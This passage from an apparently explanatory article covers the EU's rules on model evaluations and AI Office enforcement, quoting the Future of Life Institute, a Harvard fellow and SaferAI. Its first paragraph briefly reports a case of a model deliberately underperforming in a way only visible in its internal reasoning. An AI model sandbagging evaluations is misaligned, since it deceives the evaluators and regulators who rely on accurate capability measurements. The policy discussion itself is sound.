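In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute argued for deep access to models in a submission on the draft rules for evaluations. The submission cites a case in which nobody could have detected a model's deliberate underperformance without seeing its internal reasoning (Future of Life Institute, 2026). It adds that outside evaluators typically work only through an API and cannot examine the model's weights or activations. The final regulation lets the Commission request this kind of access, so its text gives the institute much of what it wanted.

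Academics are less united, partly because they study different problems. Those who work on compute tend to want early figures backed by cloud companies' records, while those who work on evaluations want deeper access to models that make larger jumps in capability. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, sees advantages in sending routine requests to every signatory of the Code. This would set a normal level of supervision and reveal gaps before they became accepted practice. Waiting for a failure would suggest that the AI Office only reacts to events.

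Routine requests to everyone would also use up staff time. Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She suggested they might start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because these had not yet produced a visible "warning shot".
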